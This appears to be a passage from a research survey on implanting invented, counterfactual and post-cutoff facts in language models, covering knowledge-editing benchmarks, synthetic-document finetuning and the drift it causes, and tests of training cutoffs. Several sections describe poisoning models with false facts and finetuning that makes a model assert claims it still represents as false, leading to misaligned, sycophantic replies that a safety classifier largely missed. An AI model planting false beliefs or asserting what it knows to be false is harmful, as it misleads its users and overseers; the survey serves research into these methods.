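The model should know the relation from real cases, such as directing a film or chairing a commission. If the relation is strange as well, a wrong answer may only mean the model didn't understand the question. Zhao and colleagues used an ordinary relation, replacing one Swiss referee with another. The experimenter also has to decide whether the relation allows more than one answer. Berglund and colleagues wrote each description to fit a single person, since a question about "a composer" would have had many correct answers.

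Pairing names and answers at random, as they did, removes clues like the Finnish surname in the half-natural test and reduces the risk of reproducing a real pair by accident. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) uses random pairing for a similar reason, to avoid both conflict with the pretraining data and contamination from it.

Random pairing can create conflicts with real facts if the answers are real. If Torrund is randomly made the mayor of Paris in 2015, the statement is counterfactual, like the claim that she chaired the African Union Commission. Making Paris her favorite city creates no conflict. Each statement should therefore be checked after pairing, even if every name in it has already been checked.

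### What FictionalQA found

Kirchenbauer and colleagues built their dataset to separate learning a document's facts from learning its exact wording. They expanded each of the 100 events into a sheet of people, places and dates, and had GPT-4o write 15 documents from each sheet, in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. GPT-4o then wrote five questions about each of the 1,500 documents.

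The researchers had GPT-4o try to answer each of the 7,500 questions with and without the document, and dropped those it could answer without it. After they also removed exact duplicates, 3,036 questions remained. They turned these into four-option multiple-choice questions.

They then trained Llama and Gemma models on the documents, but not on the questions. Only 5% of the training text was about the invented events, and the rest was ordinary web text. In trials with 50% or 100%, the models just memorised the wording. In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained on two-thirds of the events and kept the others out of training altogether. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

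| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training text | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events kept out of it | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about as on events it had read about. Without the second row, the results would have suggested that the model had learned facts about the events. The difference in gain is half a percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +4 if we treat the questions as independent. This is compatible with the model having learned some individual facts or none.

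Training on web text alone brought no such improvement, so the invented documents must have caused it. The model probably learned what kind of answer to expect. For the question of who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", the options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles", and "Thomas Bright", and only the last is a person. "Western and Eastern" was an option in about a third of all questions, and the untrained model often chose it. However, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found no single feature that explained the gains, and the overlap in words and names between the two groups of documents wasn't unusual for the questions the model had learned to answer.

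The blind check didn't prevent this because it asked for an answer in the model's own words, and a question that is impossible to answer that way can be easy with four options. Some questions had the opposite fault, with "shared suffering" as the right answer and "shared suffering and humanity" as a wrong one. The researchers later made a second set of options that avoids much of this. An experimenter should test the untrained model on the questions in their final form, with answer options of the same type, and keep some invented events out of training as a control.

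Training on the fact sheets alone improved the answers least, even though the sheets state the facts most directly and the model memorised them almost perfectly. There were far fewer sheets than documents, and each sheet was repeated many more times in training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the list format from the effect of repetition.

A model tends not to combine facts it has only memorised with other facts, as with the pairs of invented facts in the two-hop experiments. More varied training documents help the model make these connections, and so does linking the invented fact to something it already knows. For example, if Torrund's commission has its offices in Rotterdam, the experimenter can ask which country she worked in. To answer, the model has to combine the invented fact with its knowledge that Rotterdam is in the Netherlands.

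### Why familiar fiction is no substitute

Hogwarts may not be a good substitute for an invented school, even though neither exists. Dies and colleagues tested 21 models on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, and found that invented statements generally unsettled more true beliefs than familiar fiction did. For word definitions, the median model stopped accepting 49% or 67% of the true statements it had accepted before, depending on the style of the made-up words, compared with 34% for familiar fiction.

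Odd spelling could have caused the difference, so the researchers made two sets of invented names. One set copied the letter-pair frequencies of the names in the true and false statements, and the other copied those of names from fiction. If spelling were responsible, the names spelled like those in fiction should have had the same effect as fiction. Instead, they unsettled as many true city locations as the other set did, and more of the definitions.

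The researchers also included prompts of the same length and format that contained true statements on the other two subjects. The order of the conditions stayed much the same when they used 20 or 50 statements instead of 100, and when the comparison prompt contained true statements on the same subject instead of being empty. Length and spelling are therefore unlikely to explain the result. Fiction and invented material could still differ in other ways, such as how well the model knows the surrounding subject.

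It's less clear that the invented material weakened the models' knowledge. The models could answer that a statement was true, false or neither, and Dies and colleagues counted "neither" as giving up a true statement. A hundred sentences about places like Norminsk may just make a model more likely to answer "neither". This reading fits another of their results, that invented statements often led to fewer changes from rejecting a true statement to accepting it than familiar fiction did. If the models had become generally unstable, we would expect more changes in both directions.

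The internal effects were also small. When the researchers retrained a probe with the invented or fictional statements labelled as true, its classification changed for less than 2% of the true city statements, 4% of the medical ones and 8% of the definitions.

Whichever explanation is right, an experimenter can't replace Norminsk with Bikini Bottom and expect the same result. An experiment that puts invented facts in the prompt should also include questions about unrelated true facts, to detect any change in how readily the model answers "true".

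### Testing whether the model takes them for real

If the training documents read like fiction, the model may treat questions about Torrund as questions about a fictional character, like Harry Potter. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling GPT-4o to set events on Earth, leave out time travel and space travel, and avoid the word "fictional" and the phrase "In a world". They point out that an earlier dataset, *Fictional Knowledge*, relies heavily on futuristic scenarios such as interstellar travel.

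Realistic documents don't guarantee that the model takes their contents for real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, introduced a direct test. They ask the model whether something is real or fictional, begin its answer with "It is", and read off the probability of each word as the continuation. For an entity *e*, the score is

*p*(*e*) = *P*(real) / (*P*(real) + *P*(fictional))

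averaged over several wordings and system prompts. They applied it to models that they had trained, by SDF, to show one of four unusual behaviors, such as promoting themselves. The documents mentioned invented companies and other made-up things. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave these an average score of 25%. Afterwards the score was 95%, so the model clearly didn't treat them as part of a story.

However, the training also made the model start treating made-up things as real even when they appeared nowhere in its documents. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift, and measure it by subtracting the average score of fictional or made-up things from that of real ones. The difference between real and made-up things fell from 87 percentage points to 31. Scores for familiar fiction also rose, from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter and from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film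 *Blade Runner*.

Sutradhar and Roger ran the same test on Qwen3-8B with their 24 invented things and 24 real counterparts. They averaged the results of their 25 single-fact SDF models and compared the average with the result of the model they had trained on tagged statements.

| Model | Score of real things | Score of invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
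| After SDF on one fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| After training on tagged statements | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The whole loss came from invented things. The SDF models affirmed that the Irrawaddy River is real as confidently as before, but they were much more likely to say that the invented Ondari River is real too. On a separate set of 24 familiar fictions, separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. A researcher who checked for damage using only familiar fictions like Hogwarts and Darth Vader would have missed most of it.

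The loss was larger in Nutter and colleagues' experiment, but they used a bigger model, different documents and different names, so the comparison doesn't show what makes drift worse. Their probe results also showed a different pattern. In Qwen3-14B, the gap between the probe's scores for real and made-up things shrank from 30 points to 10, mainly because the average for real things fell from 76% to 60%. The average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. Reporting each group's average as well as the difference lets readers see which group's scores changed.

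One way to reduce drift is to put a marker at the start of each training document, so that the model can associate the contents with the marker. When Nutter and colleagues tried this, the average score of made-up things fell from 59% to 28%, but the model also showed the intended behavior less.

The paper's own method, called grafting, trains the original pretrained model on the documents and adds the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. With grafting, Qwen3-14B kept a separation of 70 points. In another test with five false facts, grafting avoided 73% of the drift on made-up things, but belief in the facts was somewhat weaker than after ordinary SDF (82 compared with 93 on a scale of 100). The loss was larger with Llama 3.3 70B, where the grafted models scored only 42.5 for the behaviors they were supposed to learn, compared with 74.6 after ordinary SDF.

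Drift affects how much an experimenter can conclude from a model's acceptance of an invented fact. Suppose the model gives Ilva Torrund a score of 0.90 after training. That is strong evidence of learning if similar names it has never read score 0.01, but weaker evidence if they score 0.34, as the invented things did after SDF. The experimenter should therefore invent extra names, leave them out of every training document, and test all the names before and after training.

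## Using false versions of facts the model knows

A counterfactual fact, unlike an invented one, contradicts an answer the model already has. The experimenter knows that answer, so a switch to the false version is easy to see. Research on knowledge editing adopted counterfactual facts for this reason and still relies on them. *EngramEdit* (2026), for example, tests its new editing method on a set of false statements from 2022. But the original answer can survive the edit, conflict with what should follow from the edit, or leave the model repeating a claim it doesn't accept.

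### Why editing research turned to falsehoods

Many editing studies use zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a set of questions such as which country a place is in. In the version that *EngramEdit* uses, the edit's target is the correct answer, which the model may already know. If it does, the editing method gets credit for an answer the model would have given anyway. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that GPT-2 XL gave the target answer to 22.2% of the questions before any edit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, found a figure of 36% for the newer Llama-3-8B.

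Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each replace the true object of a fact with a false one. A model has little reason to favor the false object before it is edited. False facts also make it easier to compare models with different training cutoffs. Some of the models may have already learned a true update, but none should have learned the false version as fact. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) uses false facts for this reason, to test several models at once.

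A dataset's name doesn't always show which kind of fact it contains. For example, *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes its version of zsRE as counterfactual. It's therefore worth checking the targets in two studies before comparing them.

### How CounterFact scores an edit

Each CounterFact record has a statement to edit, two paraphrases of it, and about ten prompts on neighboring subjects for which the original answer is true and should stay. If *o*\* is the new, false answer and *o*ᶜ the correct one, the edit succeeds when, after editing,

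*P*(*o*\*) > *P*(*o*ᶜ)

The efficacy score is the share of records for which this holds. Meng and colleagues also report the average difference between the two probabilities, which they call the efficacy magnitude.

One of their examples changes the physicist Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine. Suppose two methods make this edit and the probabilities come out as follows (the numbers are made up for illustration):

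| | *P*(medicine) | *P*(physics) | Difference | Counts as a success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.38 | No |
| After method A | 0.60 | 0.05 | +0.55 | Yes |
| After method B | 0.11 | 0.10 | +0.01 | Yes |

Both methods score 100% on efficacy. But after method B, the model still assigns 79% of the probability to continuations other than "medicine", so it will usually write something else. Both the magnitude and the text the model writes show this difference.

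The paraphrase score applies the same comparison to reworded prompts. The neighborhood score reverses it, checking that the true answer stays ahead for other subjects. For example, after the edit about Pierre Curie, the model should still not describe Robert Millikan as a doctor, but a model edited with MEND did. A form of finetuning that limited how far the weights could move avoided this error, but given the opening "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", that model still wrote about the discovery of radium.

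Efficacy is the easiest of these scores to raise. Ordinary finetuning of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, reached 100% efficacy, but its neighborhood score fell from 83% to 10% because the model had learned to give the new answer for nearly every subject. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) makes the neighborhood test harder by putting the edited statement before the prompt, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". A model that merely tends to repeat "Rome" is more likely to fail this version.

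#### Where the efficacy score misleads

The starting probabilities are low only on average. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of CounterFact records. (Its zsRE figure is coincidentally the same, but that measures the share of correct answers.) An editing method called Knowledge Neurons scored 28.7%, only 6.5 percentage points above the unedited model. Before editing, the figure for Llama-3-8B was 7%.

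A false answer is counterfactual for a model only if the model has learned the true one. The same record can therefore be a counterfactual fact for Llama-3-8B and closer to an obscure fact for GPT-2 XL. Experimenters can avoid this by testing their own model first and dropping every record it gets wrong.

A broken model can also score about 50% when a test compares only two answers, because a model that has lost its knowledge of a subject will prefer the false answer about half the time. Liu and colleagues applied over 20,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B one after another, using an editing method called MEMIT. Efficacy rose from 7% to 51%, but this doesn't show that about half the edits worked, because the neighborhood score fell from 90% to 49% and text quality collapsed. In a separate run on zsRE, where the model has to produce the right answer instead of ranking two, the score fell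 from 36% to 1%.

He et al. found a related weakness in the way many editing studies test answers of several tokens. The usual procedure, teacher forcing, gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer and checks whether it predicts the next one. When the models had to write answers without those tokens, methods that edit weights did poorly.

Choosing false objects at random also produces some that aren't clearly false. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reproduces a CounterFact record that changes Selma Kurz's place of employment from Vienna to London. Kurz was a soprano at the Vienna court opera, but she also sang at Covent Garden in London. Hase and colleagues raise the same objection to a record that gives "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, because a web search lists 13 professions for him. A counterfactual needs a relation with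 one right answer, such as a birthplace or the winner of an election.

### What should follow from a false fact

An experimenter can look up what else changed after a real event, but there may be nothing to look up after a false one. For example, Hase and colleagues consider telling a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so no one can say what probability the model should now give to Obama being American. Another of their examples, "The Space Needle is in London", comes with no source or surrounding conversation. A person who heard it would want to know whether someone had moved the tower, built a copy, or made a mistake.

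A test of whether a model believes a claim needs questions about what follows from the claim. If the experimenter can't justify the expected answers, a low score may be caused by flawed questions.

#### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, dealt with this by testing only consequences within two steps of the edit, which they derived with hand-written rules. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test. For an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, they are:

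| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Prince is now Carminowe's sibling |
| Combining the edit with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Reaching the edit from another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records has this sibling too |
| Another name for the subject | So does Prince Roger Nelson |
| Keeping other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
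| Leaving other relations alone | Prince's mother is the same |

The rules make scoring possible, but they sometimes give one answer where the edit allows several. For instance, the new brothers could share both parents or only a father, but under the rules, siblings have the same mother.

The methods that edited weights averaged between 38 and 66% on these tests. They scored at least 87% in every setting when the test used another name for the subject, but did much worse on the other tests. Results also depended heavily on how well known the subject was. When the researchers used ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, to make false edits to GPT-J, the model got 53.8% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects are harder because so many other facts depend on them.

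#### MQuAKE

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested chains of two to four facts. In one record, James Watt replaces Andrew Stanton as the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, moves to Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, and the answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing.

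The chain gives a definite answer only if we ignore everything outside it. Watt died in 1819, almost two centuries before the film came out. To make its other beliefs consistent with the edit, a model would have to change its beliefs about when Watt lived or when computer animation began, and it might well stop believing that Watt worked at Glasgow.

After being edited with ROME, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of the original questions. Writing out its reasoning raised the edited model's score on the chained questions to 19.9%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods hard-code a new answer instead of integrating it with the model's other knowledge.

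Some of the benchmark's edits also conflicted with edits for other questions, which is an easy mistake to make with false facts. A model that accepted all the edits at once could not have answered consistently. The researchers corrected the main test set in 2024. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) goes further by removing logically invalid edits and any question that the model couldn't answer before editing.

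Newer methods are better at spreading an edit to related facts. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) inserted 100 false facts from a revised version of MQuAKE into Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 85% of the questions it had trained on, and 75% of unseen questions whose answers should change because of the edits. So the early failures don't show that weight changes can never spread to related facts.

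#### Defining the consequences in advance

Another solution is to build a whole world in which the fact is true. Hase and colleagues generated a 204-million-token corpus from a subset of the Wikidata database and trained a small language model only on that corpus. In this world, a person's university affects their probable occupation. A statistical model given the same data calculated how probable each occupation should become after a change of university.

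The researchers then edited the language model, and it gave the new university every time. But it gave the right occupation in only 1% of cases where the new university should also have changed the person's most likely occupation. It had been right about 97% of the original occupations. Each question had a defined correct answer, so an undefined answer can't explain the errors. The model had only 83 million parameters and had failed to learn some basic logic, so the 1% isn't an estimate for larger models.

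*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts* uses an approach that takes less work: it keeps the real subject but makes the new object an invented person with a short biography. Suppose Ilva Torrund replaces Moussa Faki Mahamat as chair of the African Union Commission in 2020. If her biography gives her birthplace and languages, the experimenter knows the right answer to "Where was the chair born?". The model still has a stored answer that conflicts with the new fact, but it has no old associations with the new person. SDF's background descriptions serve the same purpose but are longer.

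### How the stored answer competes

When an edited model gets a related question wrong, it usually doesn't give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers for each of several combinations of model and editing method, and only 10 to 32% of them were the original answer. In the other cases the model declined to answer or produced something else. Returns to the old answer should be easy to spot, but counting only those will miss most of the damage.

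A method that can replace a fact the model knows with a false version may not be able to correct the model's mistakes. Hase and colleagues point out that nearly all editing evaluations test changing true answers to false ones, and that earlier work found this easier than the reverse. To measure how well a method corrects mistakes, a developer has to collect mistakes the model actually makes.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how much repetition it takes to displace a well-known fact. They paired true answers with believable false ones, such as Paris with Marseille for the capital of France, and wrote each version in the style of news, forum posts, encyclopedias and so on. They then continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 such items. The share of texts with the false version varied between runs:

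| Share of training text with the false version | Share of answers that were false afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model |

These results don't match the paper's abstract, which gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100%. When the true and false versions were equally common in the new text, the false answer was not the majority answer at any model size.

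In the first row's experiment, the rest of the training text stated the true version, so the models were trained on nine true statements for every false one. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a false claim makes up 10% of all the training text and nothing in the rest contradicts it. The training text also contained only these items, so they were far more concentrated than in an ordinary model update.

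As the amount of false text grew, the models moved from true answers to false ones, while the share of answers that fitted neither version stayed at about a quarter to a third. With only false text, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Answers about individual facts often flipped suddenly after a long period of stability, so an experimenter who tests a single checkpoint could easily catch a fact just before or just after its flip.

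The original knowledge was partly recoverable. Copying one layer's activations from the clean model into the poisoned one restored the preference for the true version in up to 56.8% of the cases where it had flipped.

Churina and colleagues also report that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialized or dated ones. This seems to conflict with Gottesman and colleagues' finding that a model was most likely to accept a false answer in its prompt when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in its training data. The two studies used different methods, and Qwen's pretraining data are secret, so outside researchers can't check how often each fact appeared in them. For now, it would be unwise to assume that famous facts are always harder to overwrite.

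### Whether real updates give the same ranking

Most users of an editing method want to add true news, so it would be reassuring if the methods that do best with falsehoods also did best with real changes. MQuAKE allows a comparison, since it has a second set of 1,868 questions based on changes to Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023, such as Rishi Sunak's becoming British prime minister. These are the shares of chained questions that GPT-J answered correctly with written reasoning, with the edits for one question at a time:

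| Method | False edits | Real updates |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 11.8% | 4.8% |
| MEND | 11.7% | 38.2% |
| MeLLo, which keeps the facts outside the model | 38.9% | 85.9% |

Among the three methods that edit weights, ROME did best with false edits and MEND did best by far with real ones. But the two sets of edits also differ in ways other than whether they are true. The false edits cover 37 relations, while the real ones cover six, mostly about who holds an office. The false edits also change up to four facts per question, and the real ones change only one. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND happens to be good at relations such as head of state.

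RippleEdits has 2,000 recent true facts and 2,000 false edits. It assumes the model never learned the true facts, so those edits add information, while the false edits replace existing answers. Any difference in results between the two sets could therefore come from whether the model already had an answer, instead of whether the new answer is true. RippleEdits also kept only test questions that the model could answer before the edit. For GPT-2, that left 29% of the questions about recent facts and 71% of those about popular subjects.

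More recent work hasn't settled the matter. In Liu and colleagues' long runs on Llama-3-8B, ordinary finetuning had the second-highest efficacy of eight methods on CounterFact, at 69%, but scored only 9% on zsRE, where RLEdit reached 82%. However, the two datasets use different question formats and scores, and a ruined model scores about 50% on CounterFact and almost nothing on zsRE, as the MEMIT result showed. Thede, Roth and colleagues found that researchers had tested editing only on small or synthetic datasets, so in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025) they built a much larger one, with over 500,000 questions about real changes to Wikidata.

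For both kinds of fact, supplying the new facts as text has worked better than editing the model's weights. MeLLo, which stores the new facts as text and consults them while answering, beat the weight-editing methods on both halves of MQuAKE. In RippleEdits, telling the model to imagine the new fact did best on average. In tests by He and colleagues, a method that retrieves relevant text also beat weight editing, both on counterfactual questions and on a set about events. This is useful for getting current answers from a model but less useful for studying belief, because prompted models often abandon a claim under pressure.

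Truth itself is unlikely to explain the changes in rank. A model whose training ended in 2023 could be edited to say that either Mahmoud Ali Youssouf or Raila Odinga was elected chair of the African Union Commission in 2025. Youssouf won, but the model has no information about the result. If an editing method works better with one name, the reason must be something else, such as how familiar or plausible the name is. A fair test of real against false updates would use pairs like this, with the same relation, the same stored answer and similar candidates.

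### Stating a falsehood without believing it

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model learns to assert a claim that it still represents as false. Earlier work had shown that finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The paper asks whether false but harmless data can have the same effect.

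Researchers sorted wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports into five levels of wrongness, then finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on one level at a time. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the answers included, in order of increasing wrongness, Madrid, London, and floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then asked the finetuned models open questions on other subjects and had a language model judge the replies. The share of misaligned replies rose from 4% after finetuning on the mildest mathematical errors to over 60% after finetuning on the most extreme.

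In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became after finetuning. The finetuned models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still preferred the true option in multiple-choice questions.

#### Twelve facts, each in a true and a false version

The second experiment is closer to knowledge editing, since it changes one fact at a time. The researchers collected 20 candidates and kept the 12 for which the original model clearly favored the truth. They rejected events after the training cutoff because the model had no belief about them that training could contradict. According to the paper, the candidates came from Wikipedia's current-events pages, and several concern news, such as the Brexit referendum and Germany's legalization of cannabis. But the 12 also include facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, so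 the results aren't only about recent events.

For each fact they wrote 120 questions that didn't presuppose either version. The questions on Brexit included a request for a short explainer for a school newsletter and one for help planning a weekend in Paris from London. The model answered them under different instructions, and the researchers then removed the instructions and finetuned on the questions and answers:

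- **True.** The model received an accurate account of the events.
- **Instructed-false.** The model was to answer incorrectly, on the basis that Remain had won by 52% to 48%, and never admit that this was false.
- **Immersive-false.** The model received a coherent account of a world where the false version was true, and a statement that it knew this to be so.

Models trained on the true versions gave concerning answers about as often as the original model. Those trained on the instructed-false versions gave them more often, and the size of the increase varied by fact.

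The researchers used a probe to measure how much each model still favored the truth. They took the probe's average score on true statements, subtracted its average score on the false versions, and divided the difference by the spread of its scores on unrelated prompts. They call this value, when measured after training, the surviving belief in the true fact. A value well above zero means the model still favors the true version internally, although it asserts the false one.

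Across the facts, surviving belief had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of misaligned answers on one set of questions, and 0.77 on another. The 0.96 appears to leave out the Pluto fact, which produced more misalignment than the probe predicted. With 11 facts, the 95% interval for the 0.96 correlation is about 0.85 to 0.99. The interval for the 0.77 correlation is much wider, roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

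A correlation across facts can't show that surviving belief causes the misalignment. Denying which ocean is the largest differs from misreporting a vote in many ways, including how absurd the answers sound, and absurd answers might cause the misalignment directly.

#### The effect of a coherent story

The comparison between the two false versions is stronger evidence because it keeps the fact the same. The immersive version produced less misalignment for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 on the second, with no difference for mitochondria. After immersive training, the probe usually scored the false version as more true than the real one. The benefit was largest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for some of the news items, including one about Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

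The two instructions changed more than belief. A model told to answer incorrectly may write differently from one given a story to tell. A simple classifier based on word counts distinguished the two kinds of answer 89% of the time for facts it had trained on, but only 60% of the time for a new fact, where guessing gives 50%. The instructed-false answers also scored higher on a measure of sycophancy for all seven facts checked in this way, though the researchers acknowledge that this measure may reflect their instruction never to qualify the claim. Even at the same level of surviving belief, the immersive models were less misaligned, so something besides that belief must matter.

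The harm would have been hard to predict by reading the data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false dataset it screened, compared with 76% of the bad medical advice.

### When contradiction disturbs other measurements

These results complicate any experiment that implants a counterfactual fact and then measures something else. Suppose a team trains a model to say that Remain won the Brexit referendum, then tests whether a lie detector works on it. In the experiments with graded wrong answers, training shifted the models' activations towards dishonesty and overconfidence even on neutral questions. If the detector fires more often after training, it may be responding to this general shift rather than to the lie about Brexit.

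The side effects can also be ordinary. For the two facts where Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked side effects in detail, general knowledge scores stayed within about a point of the original model's, but the instructed-false models were five to eight points worse at following instructions than those trained on the truth. Churina and colleagues found that a model trained on the claim that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck often ignored requests to answer in a particular format, and that commonsense reasoning declined in the poisoned models generally. A test that needs a one-letter answer could record either problem as a change of belief.

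The general changes also depend on the training method. Churina and colleagues found that their models' scores on standard alignment tests changed little, even though the models adopted many of the false answers. They trained on text in many styles, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on an assistant's replies and finetuned only a small set of added weights. SDF, which neither team tested, may cause less misalignment because it tends to produce deeper belief. Egregious facts could be an exception, since models often reject them even after SDF.

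An experimenter can check whether training on a false fact has side effects by training a second model on the true version, with the same questions and style of answer, and then asking both models unrelated questions. If only the model trained on the false version gives more misaligned replies or follows instructions less well, a difference between the two on an honesty test can't be attributed to the implanted fact alone. Testing whether the model still believes the true version also shows whether it has accepted the false claim or only learned to state it. If the experiment doesn't require the model to contradict itself, it is safer to train it on a coherent account of why the false version is true.

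## Using events after the training cutoff

A false statement about an event after the training cutoff doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, so it should cause fewer of the side effects that counterfactual facts can have. Real events, unlike most invented ones, also involve people and places that appear in the training data. A model taught that Raila Odinga became chair of the African Union Commission in 2025 can combine this with what it has learned about his career and Kenyan politics.

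The true outcome of an event after the training cutoff, here Mahmoud Ali Youssouf's victory, is as new to the model as the false one. Sutradhar and Roger wrote a true counterpart for every false statement in their set, including those about post-cutoff events.

These advantages depend on the model's training data containing nothing about the event, and on the model not assigning a high probability to any one outcome. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

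### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers publish a cutoff date mainly to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn researchers not to treat it as a guarantee that the model has no newer information. The date may apply only to the pretraining text, and training on user ratings collected later can add newer information.

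A model can also have absorbed less than its training cutoff suggests. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. They collected monthly copies of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well models predicted each month's copies. Models trained on The Pile did best on copies from around March 2020, the date of The Pile's Wikipedia text. Models trained on RedPajama did best on copies from 2019, although their training data included Wikipedia as it stood in March 2023.

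The researchers found that this gap arises because web pages collected in one year include many copies of older Wikipedia articles, and the software that removes duplicates misses versions that differ slightly. RedPajama was therefore trained on the 2023 articles along with many older versions. This kind of effective cutoff is the wrong date for an experimenter who needs events absent from the training data, since a model that best matches the Wikipedia of 2019 may still have been trained on text about an event from 2022.

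A later method estimates the end of the training data from verb tense. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and found the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" had a higher combined probability than "was" and "were". For 13 models without assistant training, the estimate was wrong by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. It was too early for eight models and too late for one, so an experimenter who relied on it could easily choose events that the model had read about. The estimate also changed during training, rising from 2022 to 2024 in OLMo-2-7B after a second stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected collection of text.

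Other researchers directly test what models know about dated events. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which a model's scores suddenly dropped. Many models had more than one such drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. The researchers suggest that separate stages of training may have caused the drops.

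Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, used US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions instead. Both teams tested Llama 3.3 70B, the model in which Slocum and colleagues implanted their 24 false facts. Its knowledge ended at very different dates for the two subjects:

| Evidence about Llama 3.3 70B | Date |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on financial facts falls to chance (Qian and colleagues) | After mid-2021 |
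| Scores on news questions drop (Pęzik and colleagues) | February 2023 and September 2023 |
| Stated cutoff | December 2023 |
| Release | December 2024 |

The model's financial knowledge may have ended so early because exact figures appear in fewer texts than major news does, and because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. But the model may still know some later facts even if its average accuracy on them is at chance.

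The release date is a safer limit than the stated cutoff, at least for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't add anything to the released weights. Slocum and colleagues' five post-cutoff events, which date from December 2024 to June 2025, all fall after the model's release. The earliest, the fall of the Assad regime, came two days after it. For experiments that need earlier events, Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

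Asking a model for its training cutoff is not a reliable way to find it. The answer from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was September 2021, but OpenAI states July 2024, and the model's scores on news questions dropped starting with events from September 2023.

### Events the model can predict

A model may be able to predict the outcome of an event that is not in its training data. Moussa Faki Mahamat began his second four-year term at the African Union Commission in 2021, and the rules don't allow a third. A model whose data end in 2023 can therefore predict that he would leave in about 2025, and only his successor's name would be new information.

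Paleka and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. News reports in October had already discussed a November visit, and the researchers acknowledge that the model could have guessed the date rather than known it.

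Pęzik and colleagues removed predictable questions by hand. A language model drafted about 8,400 candidates from news articles, and the researchers kept a fifth of them. For example, they rejected questions about the dates of Cinco de Mayo and Rosh Hashanah but accepted one about the date the actor Adan Canto died. Some of the questions they kept were easy to guess, such as who won a tennis match between two named players. One model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which the researchers attribute to guesses and scoring errors.

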